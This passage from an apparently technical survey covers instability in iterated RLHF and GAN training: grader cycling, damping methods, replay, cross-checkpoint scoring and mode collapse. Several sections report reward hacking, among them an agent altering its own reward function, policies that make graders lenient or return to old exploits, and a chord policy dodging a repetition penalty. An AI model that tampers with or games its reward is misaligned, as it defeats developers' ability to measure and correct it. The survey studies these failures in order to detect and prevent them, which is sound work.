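*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to leave the response term out. In its example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward function wrongly rewards rocks, but a visit to the user corrects this. The agent can also change the reward function's settings by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that plans for the highest total reward changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both. An agent that always plans as if its current reward function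 will last has no reason to change the settings or avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

In ordinary iterated RLHF, the policy resembles an agent that treats its current reward function as permanent. Such an agent may exploit the grader's existing errors, but it has no incentive to influence the next grader. Adding the response term gives the policy that incentive. Everitt and colleagues' conclusion that an agent of the first kind lacks the incentive depends on assumptions, such as that the reward function doesn't itself affect the environment.

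Another approach is to make the grader impossible for the policy to influence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask. They call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change the reward function it should expect to learn. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, asking only reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. The grader that counts sources is riggable, since its weight depends on which answers the policy submits for labelling.

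Armstrong and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent with whatever reward function it would have learned by following a fixed, safe policy. In RLHF, this could mean fitting the grader only to outputs of the reference model. The policy couldn't influence such a grader, but it could still exploit the grader's errors, as it could with any fixed grader. If developers want labels to correct the errors the policy exploits, they have to let the policy's outputs affect what the grader learns.

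A policy can also learn to anticipate grader updates without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that adding meta-learning, an outer process that improves how a model learns, can lead a system to change its own future inputs to perform better. A developer who runs several co-training runs and keeps the one with the highest score after many grader updates could create a similar incentive, because this selects for policies that make their graders lenient. The developer can avoid rewarding that leniency by comparing the runs on fresh labels or known right answers instead.

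### When the correction is worth its cost

The computation needed for unrolling grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps. If the grader is trained on labels, each simulated step would also need labels for outputs that no annotator has seen. The exact form of FPO requires inverting a matrix with one row per grader weight, which is infeasible for a large model. The relaxed form adds only one gradient calculation per output, but it also requires the output's true quality. The lookahead form is the only one of the three that developers could add to an ordinary run without collecting more labels.

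The derivation also assumes that the grader's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Without this, the grader may have several best responses and the formula may not predict its next update. Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed for a small neural-network grader at all 81 points they examined. Replacing the Hessian with the identity nevertheless left the direction of the correction much the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical directions).

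In the Llama experiment, only the last layer of the grader was trainable, and the comparison loss is convex in that layer's weights. The experiment therefore comes closer to meeting the assumption, but it doesn't show how well the correction works when the whole grader learns. It also ran on a laptop, with answers of at most 32 tokens during training, so it provides little evidence about large models or long answers.

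Simpler changes, such as using a larger grader, may remove much of the need for the policy to anticipate the grader's updates. Every form of the correction shrinks as the grader's errors shrink, and outputs the grader already scores correctly need no correction. In a simulation with a known true utility, Gauthier and colleagues found that ordinary training stayed far from the best outcome when the grader had two hidden layers of 32 units. Widening both layers to 256 units largely eliminated the problem. This fits the GAN results, in which unrolling helped most when the discriminator was very small.

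Keeping old data helped too. In the same simulation, enlarging the store of recent examples from 1 to 500 didn't reliably prevent collapse, but keeping the full history brought ordinary training close to the best outcome, even with the small grader. Similarly, when Wolf and colleagues tried several ways to carry information from one round to the next with language models, training the grader on the preference data from all rounds so far raised true quality by far the most. This method doesn't require estimating the grader's next update, but it does require more grader training each round.

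## Recognising cycles and damping them

A policy and a grader can also fail to settle by cycling. The policy finds an exploit, the grader learns to penalise it, and the policy moves to another. If learning about the second exploit makes the grader worse at penalising the first, the policy can return to the first and the cycle repeats. The generator in Metz and colleagues' experiment behaved like this as it moved from cluster to cluster. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) explains that the generator left each cluster when the discriminator had learned to reject it.

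### Why two learners can circle

A single model trained by gradient descent moves downhill on one loss, so with small enough steps it can't return to an earlier point. Two models with different losses don't move downhill on any common function, so their joint path can end in a loop, as Jin and colleagues note.

The simplest example is the payoff $xy$. Let $x$ be how far the policy leans towards exploit A over exploit B, and let $y$ be how much more harshly the grader scores A than B. The policy changes $x$ to make $xy$ small, and the grader changes $y$ to make it large. The only resting point is $x=y=0$. With a step size of 0.1 and simultaneous updates, the two models move by

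$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.1\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.1\,x_t$$

Suppose the policy starts at $x=1$ and the grader at $y=0$. The grader begins to penalise A, so the policy moves away from it. The penalty on A is largest when $x$ reaches zero, so the policy continues past zero towards B. The grader then begins to penalise B, and the policy eventually turns back towards A. One full cycle takes about 63 steps.

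Squaring and adding the two equations shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from zero by 1.01. After 1,000 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. If the models instead take turns, so that the grader responds to the policy's new $x$, the quantity $x^2+y^2-0.1xy$ never changes. The pair then keeps circling zero on a fixed ellipse, and its distance stays within 3% of where it started.

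### Adding a pull towards zero

A pull of strength $c$ moves a model back by $0.1c$ times its distance from zero at every step. The table shows what this does to a pair that starts at a distance of 1:

| Updates | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous, no pull | 145 |
| Alternating, no pull | about 1 |
| Simultaneous, pull of 0.1 on both models | 0.007 |
| Simultaneous, pull of 0.1 on the policy only | about 1 |
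| Simultaneous, pull of 0.2 on the policy only | 0.007 |

A KL penalty resembles the last two rows because it acts only on the policy. With simultaneous updates, a pull on one model must exceed the step size for the pair to converge, and a pull equal to the step size only stops the cycle from growing. Raising the learning rate may therefore restart a cycle that the same penalty used to damp. With alternating updates, any positive pull is enough for convergence.

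A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, which may not be at the equilibrium. This does little harm in this game. If the pull is towards $x=1$ with a strength of 0.2, the policy still settles at $x=0$, and the grader settles at $y=0.2$, which cancels the pull.

### Gradient penalties in GANs

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a minimal GAN called the Dirac-GAN. All the real data lie at zero. The generator outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope $\psi$. The slope pushes the generator towards zero but is steepest when the generator arrives there, so it pushes the generator out on the other side. Even a generator that starts exactly at zero gets pushed away if the slope isn't already flat, because nothing makes the discriminator flatten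 it.

Near the equilibrium, the Dirac-GAN with Goodfellow and colleagues' loss is the $xy$ game at half speed. Simultaneous updates spiral outwards at every learning rate, and alternating updates circle. The remedy is to penalise the discriminator for the squared size of its gradient on real data, which in the Dirac-GAN amounts to a cost of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. This is a pull on one model, the grader this time. The behaviour near the equilibrium then depends on the eigenvalues

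$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}$$

The real part of the eigenvalues is negative for any positive $\gamma$, so with small enough learning rates the pair spirals inwards. At $\gamma=1$ the square root in the eigenvalues is zero and the rotation disappears. A popular alternative penalty, which holds the gradient near 1 instead of 0, doesn't make the Dirac-GAN converge, because the discriminator keeps moving the generator even when it is already correct.

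Mescheder and colleagues extended the proof to general GANs, but only for training that starts close to an equilibrium. They also assumed that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation. In practice, the penalty let them train on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, while training without it soon led to mode collapse.

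The restriction to starting points near the equilibrium matters. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on the images of three handwritten digits that Metz and colleagues had used. With the penalty on real images alone, training diverged early, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. The discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so a penalty on real images does little to restrain the discriminator on generated ones. Adding the same penalty on generated images made training stable.

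The resulting model, R3GAN, is evidence that GAN training no longer deserves its reputation for instability. It drops most of the tricks in StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, and still does better on a standard set of face photographs. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, is 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. But Huang and colleagues had to keep the learning rate small and avoid momentum and normalisation layers, because training often failed without these precautions.

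Their discriminator compares each generated image with a real one, using the same function as the Bradley–Terry loss. They prove that training on such comparisons without a penalty doesn't always converge. The discriminator that Chi and colleagues used for distillation learns from similar comparisons, so the comparisons alone don't protect it from cycling either.

A penalty on gradients has no direct equivalent for discrete text. Penalising large scores would be a rough substitute, and the result for R3GAN suggests applying the penalty to the policy's answers as well as the reference answers. Training algorithms that rescale rewards within each group of answers would partly undo the penalty's effect, because they enlarge small score differences before updating the policy.

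### Letting the grader learn faster

Another remedy is to give the two models different learning rates. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues proved in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) that training converges if the discriminator learns much faster than the generator. The proof also assumes that both learning rates shrink towards zero, with the generator's shrinking faster, and that the weights stay bounded. The gradients must change smoothly, which rules out the common ReLU networks. Finally, the discriminator must settle at a best response to any fixed generator, and the generator must settle when the discriminator stays at that best response.

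The $xy$ game breaks the assumption about the discriminator, because whenever $x$ isn't zero the grader can keep gaining by making $y$ larger and so has no best response. With a policy step of 0.01 and a grader step of 0.1, the two still spiral outward, and the spiral grows by about 65% in 1,000 steps. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that unequal learning rates didn't help the Dirac-GAN. Pulling $y$ toward zero with strength $c$ gives the grader a best response, $y=x/c$, and Heusel and colleagues suggest weight decay for this purpose.

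A label-trained grader is better placed than a discriminator in this respect. If it is linear in its weights and minimises squared error with some regularisation, it has a single best fit to any given policy's outputs. The theorem also doesn't require the two losses to be opposites. But developers seldom reduce learning rates as the proof requires, so the theorem supports letting the grader learn faster but doesn't guarantee that the run will settle.

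### Extrapolating and averaging

Optimistic updates use the last two gradients to anticipate the next one. Instead of the current gradient $g_t$, each model follows $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, which adds the gradient's latest change. When the models circle the equilibrium, the gradient keeps turning, and this correction tilts each step inwards. With simultaneous updates and no pull, optimistic updates reduce the distance from the equilibrium in the $xy$ game to about 0.6% of its starting value in 1,000 steps.

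Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) proved in *Training GANs with Optimism* that, with optimistic training, the final weights converge in games of this form, where the payoff is linear in each player's choice. They also trained a small GAN to learn the average of a normal distribution. Ordinary training circled the answer, and adding momentum, extra discriminator steps or a gradient penalty that pushes the gradient's norm towards 1 only narrowed the loop. Optimistic training reached the answer, though it needed reasonably large batches when gradients were estimated from samples. Policy gradients are especially noisy. If the noise in successive estimates is independent, each optimistic step has five times the variance of an ordinary one, although the next step cancels part of the extra noise.

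Averaging changes only which weights the developers keep, so the training itself is unaffected. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) compares a plain average of all past weights with an exponential average, which gives recent weights more influence. In the $xy$ game with alternating updates, the plain average converges to zero. An exponential average that keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step continues to circle, but at about 1% of the original distance from zero. With simultaneous updates, the weights spiral outward too fast for averaging to help. After 1,000 steps, even the plain average is about 1.4 from zero, farther away than the starting point.

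For real GANs, the exponential average usually worked better than a plain average, because a plain average includes weights from early in training. The exponential average also improved generators trained with optimistic updates or gradient penalties on data in 16 clusters. Yazıcı and colleagues conclude that these training methods don't necessarily converge in realistic games and can still cycle.

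Averaging the policy is less useful when it alternates between two exploits, because the average policy would probably use both. Averaging the scores of past graders makes more sense, because it can make honesty the best choice, as in the earlier two-exploit game. These averaged scores would have to serve as the policy's reward, unlike an average kept outside the training loop.

### A run that settles in the wrong place

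A run can stop moving without being at a Nash equilibrium, as the earlier example $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ shows. With equal, very small steps, the two players circle the origin. If the maximiser learns faster, they converge to the origin, even though the minimiser would gain by moving away if the maximiser stood still. The example meets Heusel and colleagues' stability assumptions, so their theorem guarantees convergence here, but the limit is not the local Nash equilibrium they describe.

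Jin and colleagues show that when the follower learns much faster than the leader, the stable points of training are local Stackelberg equilibria, apart from some degenerate cases. At a fixed ratio of learning rates, training can also settle at points that are not equilibria for either order of play.

Damping methods don't remove false resting points, which are stable but aren't local Nash equilibria, and can add more of them. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, proved that, with small steps, every stable resting point of ordinary updates is also stable under optimistic updates, which can have additional stable points. *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019) proposes an algorithm that can stop only at local Nash equilibria. On a test problem with three such equilibria and one false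 resting point, existing methods could end at any of the four. Developers who have damped a cycle therefore still need the frozen-grader test.

### What is proved for constrained RLHF

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) apply optimistic updates to language models in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They study constrained RLHF, where the policy should be as helpful as possible while keeping its average safety score above a threshold. The standard method adds the safety score to the reward with a weight $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises $\lambda$ when the average safety score is below the threshold and lowers it when the score is above. The policy and the multiplier can cycle much as $x$ and $y$ do.

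If the policy can be any distribution over answers, Li and colleagues prove that optimistic updates bring both to the optimum at a geometric rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]+\|\lambda^*-\lambda_t\|^2\ \le\ C\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad 0<\rho<1$$

The bound applies to the last policy in the run, which is the one developers deploy, rather than to an average over the run. It assumes bounded rewards, a reference model that gives every answer nonzero probability, and at least one policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin. For a policy with ordinary network weights, the proof guarantees only that training ends within a distance of the optimum that depends on the errors in the policy updates.

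In a toy problem with two possible answers, standard updates did not converge even with a KL penalty of 0.05, but optimistic updates did. Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with deliberately large steps. They applied the optimistic update only to the multiplier, which adds almost no computation, and the policy scored higher on helpfulness and safety. Those scores came from the same kind of learned models that supplied the reward, so they don't rule out reward hacking.

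In this work, the policy's opponent is a set of weights on frozen reward models. The theorem therefore applies when developers adjust those weights during training, but not when the grader itself is learning, because its loss is then neither linear in its parameters nor the opposite of the policy's objective.

### Telling a cycle from a correction

Three patterns can look alike over a short stretch of training. In a correction, an exploit spreads, the grader learns to penalise it, and it does not return. In drift, some quantity such as answer length keeps moving in one direction. In a sustained cycle, an exploit keeps returning after the grader suppresses it, without becoming weaker.

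In one experiment, Damani and colleagues saw hacking rise briefly around step 30 and soon fall back to nearly zero, so this was a correction. They also saw large swings in story length when the discriminator read the full text, which look more like a cycle. Unstable policy updates could also produce such swings, so we can't tell from length alone whether the discriminator's preferences were reversing each time.

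A run that looks steady may just be too short to show a cycle. In the $xy$ game, one cycle takes about $2\pi$ divided by the square root of the product of the two step sizes, which is 63 steps when both are 0.1 and 628 when both are 0.01. Some developers, including Kirchner and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues, retain training examples from earlier rounds, which should suppress cycles, so we can learn little from their results about how often runs without such measures would cycle.

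### Why old examples damp cycles

Keeping old outputs and their labels in the training data, known as replay, works directly against the forgetting that a cycle needs. Take the two exploits again, with an honest answer that scores 0.6, and suppose the grader's scores for A and B always add up to 1. Both exploits are worthless, so every label for them is 0. If $p$ is the share of A among the exploits in the training data, the least-squares fit gives A a score of $1-p$ and B a score of $p$. In each round, the policy moves entirely to the highest-scoring option, starting with A:

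| Labels used to fit the grader | Policy's choice in successive rounds |
|---|---|
| Latest round | A, B, A, B, A, B, … |
| Latest two rounds | A, B, honest, A, B, honest, … |
| All rounds | A, B, honest, honest, honest, honest, … |

If the grader trains on all past labels, it gives each exploit 0.5 after two rounds, and the policy gains nothing by returning to one. Training only on recent labels lengthens the cycle without ending it. While the policy is honest, the examples of A drop out of the data, and the grader becomes vulnerable to A again. If the grader kept ten rounds of labels, nine honest rounds would separate each pair of hacking rounds, and a developer could easily mistake those nine rounds for success. This fits the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, in which only the full history worked reliably.

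A grader with more capacity could learn to score both exploits at 0. It would still need replay if training on B changed weights that also affect the score of A, as often happens in neural networks.

Replay works only if the developers train the grader until it fits both the old and new examples. In the $xy$ game, suppose the grader's data are a running average of past $x$, with 10% weight on the newest value. If each refit sets $y$ equal to that average, this has the same effect as a pull of strength 1 on the grader, and the distance from zero halves about every 15 steps. If each update instead adds only 0.1 times the average to $y$, the grader reacts too late, and the distance doubles about every 27 steps.

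Old labels stay valid, because an answer that deserved a low score in round 1 still deserves it in round 50. Old examples can mislead a discriminator, though, because its optimal score for an answer depends on how often the current policy gives that answer. Suppose the student now matches the teacher, which answers in manner A 80% of the time. If half of the student examples come from an old student that used A only 20% of the time, A and B appear equally often in those examples. The discriminator then scores A above B by $\log 4$, or about 1.39, which pushes the student's use of A above 80%. The error disappears as newer outputs replace the old ones. Yazıcı and colleagues mention a GAN method that also uses replay, training the discriminator on samples from a mixture of past generators.

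### Scoring old policies with new graders

The most direct way to detect a cycle is to save the grader and a sample of the policy's outputs at regular intervals, and to score every sample with every grader. The scores form a table with one row per policy and one column per grader. In this invented example, each policy trained against the previous grader, and the developers then refitted the grader to that policy's outputs:

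| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Policy 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Policy 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Policy 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each grader is accurate on the policy whose outputs it has just learned from, so the cycle doesn't show on the diagonal. It shows in the first row, where grader 1 learned that policy 1's answers were poor, grader 2 forgot it, grader 3 relearned it and grader 4 forgot it again. The entries below the diagonal are the scores of newer policies under older graders. Policy 3 got 0.9 from grader 2, which it had trained against, but grader 1 would have given it 0.3. When an older grader catches an exploit that a newer one misses, the newer grader has lost knowledge that it still needs to score the current policy correctly.

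After a lasting correction, policy 1 would score about 0.2 in every column. If the policy's true quality were improving, most graders would score later policies above earlier ones. If every score in a column is higher by the same amount, the only change may be in the grader's scale, because comparisons don't determine its zero point. Developers can remove this effect by having every grader score the same set of reference answers and subtracting its average score on them.

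Saving a checkpoint once per lap would catch the policy at the same point of the loop every time, and the run would look as if it had settled. Saving several times per lap avoids this, and irregular intervals help when the length of a lap is unknown. Scoring takes little compute because it needs no further training, and with 500 saved outputs from each of ten checkpoints, ten graders give 50,000 scores in total. Only the column for true quality needs new labels, and a small sample from each row is enough to show whether a high score is deserved.

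## Preventing a loss of diversity

Even when training converges and the policy scores well with an accurate grader, the policy can give nearly the same answer every time. This is harmless when a question has one right answer, but it is a problem when developers want several candidates to choose from or when people will see many of the outputs together. GAN researchers call the equivalent failure "mode collapse", and many people use the same term for language models, although the causes and remedies differ.

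### Why GANs lose variety

*PacGAN* notes that a generator reaches the optimum of the GAN objective only if it reproduces the real distribution. A generator that produces only a handful of different images has therefore failed to reach the intended solution.

Training may get stuck far from the best solution. In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing proved that a class of GAN losses that judge real and generated examples separately, including the original GAN loss, has exponentially many regions where this can happen. These regions, called bad basins, look like mode collapse. A loss that compares each generated example with a real one has no bad basins, and Huang and colleagues chose such a loss for R3GAN.

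Randomness in training may also contribute to the loss of diversity. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) reports that GANs trained without randomness can memorise their training data and lose almost no modes. Evidently, neither the size of those networks nor their objective prevented them from covering the data.

### When a single answer is the optimum

When a policy is trained against a fixed reward with no KL penalty, and one output scores higher than all the others, successful training removes all variety. The optimal policy gives that output every time, just as a generator would against a fixed discriminator.

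With a KL penalty, the optimum is the reweighted reference model already described for RLHF. To derive it, let $r(y)$ be the score of output $y$, and define a distribution

$$G(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log[G(y)/\pi_{ref}(y)]+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the policy's objective cancels the reference model:

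$$\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,G)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=G$. So $G$ is the only optimum, and training with a KL penalty amounts to matching the policy to $G$.

Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of output equally often, and the grader scores them 1, 0.9 and 0.5:

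| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Score 1 | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 0.004% | 0.99 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

At $\beta=0.05$ the second kind is only slightly worse than the first, yet the policy gives it about a seventh as often.

Juneja and colleagues derive the same optimum and conclude that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the reference model might give keeps a nonzero probability. The conclusion is correct only in that narrow sense. In the example, the weakest kind keeps a probability of about 1 in 25,000, which is too low for a user to notice that it is still there.

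### Is KL-regularised training built to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective has a narrow optimum, so better optimisation can't help. They start from the ratio between the optimal probabilities of two outputs, in which $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

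With $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, if the reference model gives two outputs equally often, the one that scores 0.1 higher becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

Equal scores cause a different problem. Many training runs give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the last term is zero for any two correct answers. If the reference model gives one of them 15 times as often as the other, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. When both the scores and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which output is more likely under the optimal policy. In one of the paper's examples, a common output scores 0.75 and a rarer one scores 1, and the more likely output changes at $\beta\approx0.132$.

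Replacing the usual penalty with the forward KL divergence, $D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi)$, doesn't reliably preserve diversity, despite its reputation for covering every mode. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, as a penalty on a reward objective, it leads to a different family of optimal policies, which can also be narrow.

To test the argument, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to print either 1 or 2. Both answers earned full reward. Across all the penalty strengths and random seeds they tried, all but one run with the ordinary objective ended up printing only one number. In most runs that number was 1, which the starting model was already more likely to print.

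This result supports their practical warning better than it supports their explanation. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's proportions, so a run that ends up printing only 2 isn't at the optimum. Something in the training process must also narrow the policy.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, without a KL penalty, a policy that gives only correct answers earns the same reward however it divides probability among them, so the dynamics of training determine the division. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another 20%, and wrong answers the rest. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable logit, a number whose exponential sets the answer's relative probability. A policy-gradient step raises the logits of the two correct answers by 0.12 and 0.04 times the step size. The more common answer gains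 a larger lead because the policy samples it more often, even though the other is just as good. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the same feedback in the training of image generators.

Developers can tell the two causes apart by comparing the policy's actual log-ratio for two answers with the one the formula predicts, because a language model gives the probability of any output. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their scores differ by 0.1, and $\beta=0.05$. The policy should then give the higher-scoring answer about 7 times as often as the other. If it gives that answer 1,000 times as often, the policy is narrower than its objective requires, and the developers should look at the training procedure as well as the reward.

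I found no direct rebuttal among later papers, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns the blame differently.

It attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty opposes. The formula supports this view, because strengthening the penalty moves the optimum back towards the reference model. The penalty therefore doesn't narrow the policy, but it is often too weak to preserve much variety.

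### Rewards that favour variety

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that all good outputs become equally likely at the optimum. The developers choose a threshold for a good output, and the algorithm picks an anchor $z$, the good output in the batch that the reference model considers most likely. Every good output $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big[\log\pi_{ref}(z)-\log\pi_{ref}(y)\big]$$

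Putting this reward into the formula for $G$ cancels $\pi_{ref}(y)$, so all good outputs get the same probability. In the example with three kinds of output, a threshold of 0.9 and $\beta=0.05$ would give the first two kinds about 50% each. GX-Chen and colleagues call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In many MARA runs on the task with two numbers, the policy printed 1 and 2 about equally often.

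For longer text, giving every acceptable output equal probability favours the kinds of output that can be worded in more ways. If one idea has ten acceptable wordings and another has one, MARA's optimum makes the first idea ten times as likely as the second.

The method also carries a risk when the grader is imperfect. Above the threshold, the added reward exactly offsets the KL penalty's bias toward outputs the reference model is likely to produce. If the grader overrates an exploit enough to put it above the threshold, training therefore favors it as much as a good answer, even if the reference model would almost never produce it.

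*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so an outcome becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common. The scaled rewards are equal when the probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. The three kinds of output would then have probabilities of about 42%, 37% and 21%. This keeps more variety than MARA, but it makes the policy produce the weakest kind about a fifth of the time.

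### How much variety training costs

GX-Chen and colleagues also measured variety on open-ended questions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward model, using two standard algorithms. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, and RLOO compares it with the average of the other answers. A separate reward model scored the results on test questions:

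| Model | Test score | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training made the answers more varied in wording and less varied in meaning. The number of distinct answers barely changed relative to its standard error of about 0.25. The loss of diversity was much milder than in the task with two numbers, so a run of ordinary length won't necessarily reach a narrow optimum. MARA raised the number of distinct answers but didn't restore the variety of meaning. Developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which measure they track.

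In tasks with checkable answers, a loss of diversity can reduce the chance of success over several attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often raises pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, while lowering pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 94%. If training makes it always solve one and never the other, both figures become 50%.

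### What a grader can detect

A reward model that scores outputs one at a time isn't trained to penalize repetition. The thousandth copy of a good answer deserves the same label as the first, so retraining the model on fresh labels doesn't help. Retraining would help only if the labels depended on other outputs, for instance because annotators judged several answers together.

A discriminator that keeps learning from the policy's outputs does penalize repetition. As in distillation from a teacher, its optimal score for an answer is $\log(\tau/\pi)$, where $\tau$ is now the distribution of human answers and $\pi$ is the policy's distribution, so an answer's score falls as the policy gives it more often. This pushes the policy towards giving each answer as often as humans do. If the developers freeze the discriminator, the scores no longer depend on how often the policy gives each answer, and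 this pressure disappears.

Adding a discriminator to a task reward still involves a trade-off between reward and variety. The discriminator's average score over the policy's own outputs is $-D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, up to a constant. If the score enters the reward with weight $w$, the combined objective has the same form as the KL-penalized one, with the human distribution $\tau$ in place of the reference model and $w$ in place of $\beta$. With a small weight, the discriminator preserves variety no better than a weak KL penalty would. The discriminator's advantages are that it needs only samples of human work, not their probabilities, and that human work may be more varied than the reference model's.

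A discriminator of limited size can also miss a lack of variety. Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator with $p$ parameters can't tell the real distribution from a random sample of about

$$m\approx\frac{p\log(p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

real examples by more than a margin of $\epsilon$, leaving out constants. A generator that merely repeats those examples would therefore pass. The proof works because a network of limited size can represent only a limited number of substantially different discriminators. A large enough sample gives nearly the right average for all of them at once. Showing the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because its size is the limit.

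With a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, the sample would contain at least 100 million examples, even without the logarithmic factor. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how a generator could fool the discriminator with only a handful of images, which even a small discriminator should be able to detect.

A loss of diversity may matter more for a policy that answers prompts. If the policy always gives the same human-like answer to a given prompt, a discriminator that sees one answer per prompt will still see a varied collection. Arora and colleagues don't discuss prompts, but their counting argument suggests that the discriminator couldn't detect the repetition if there were enough prompts. The natural remedy is to show it several answers to the same prompt together, much as *PacGAN* does with images.

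The theorem has little bearing on a label-trained grader. Even a grader of unlimited size would not be trained to penalise repetition across outputs, because its labels concern the quality of each output separately.

### A discriminator for live accompaniment

The most detailed test of a discriminator as a remedy comes from music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords along with a melody. The policy must choose each chord before hearing the melody note it will accompany. It first learned from existing songs, then learned through reinforcement learning to adapt to a player and recover from mistakes.

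The main reward came from learned models that score how well the chords fit the melody. Policies trained on this reward relied on a few safe chords that fit almost any melody. A rule already penalised playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a policy can avoid that penalty by alternating between two chords. One musician complained that an earlier system, ReaLchords, kept giving "the same two chords".

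Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The policy receives an extra reward of $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a sequence is real. Repetitive sequences get little of this reward because they are easy to recognise as artificial, while realistic sequences that ignore the melody lose the reward for harmony.

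The discriminator learns in two stages. For the first 200 policy updates, it learns after every fifth one. After that, it learns only when the extra reward has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates. An optimal discriminator would keep this average at or below $\log 2$, about 0.69, so a higher value suggests that the discriminator has fallen behind. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator updated 67 times, only 27 of them in the second stage.

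The researchers measured harmony as the share of time that the melody note belongs to the current chord. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different patterns in a set of outputs. The last two columns use a collection of songs that the chord policies never trained on:

| System | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, new songs | Diversity, new songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
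| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
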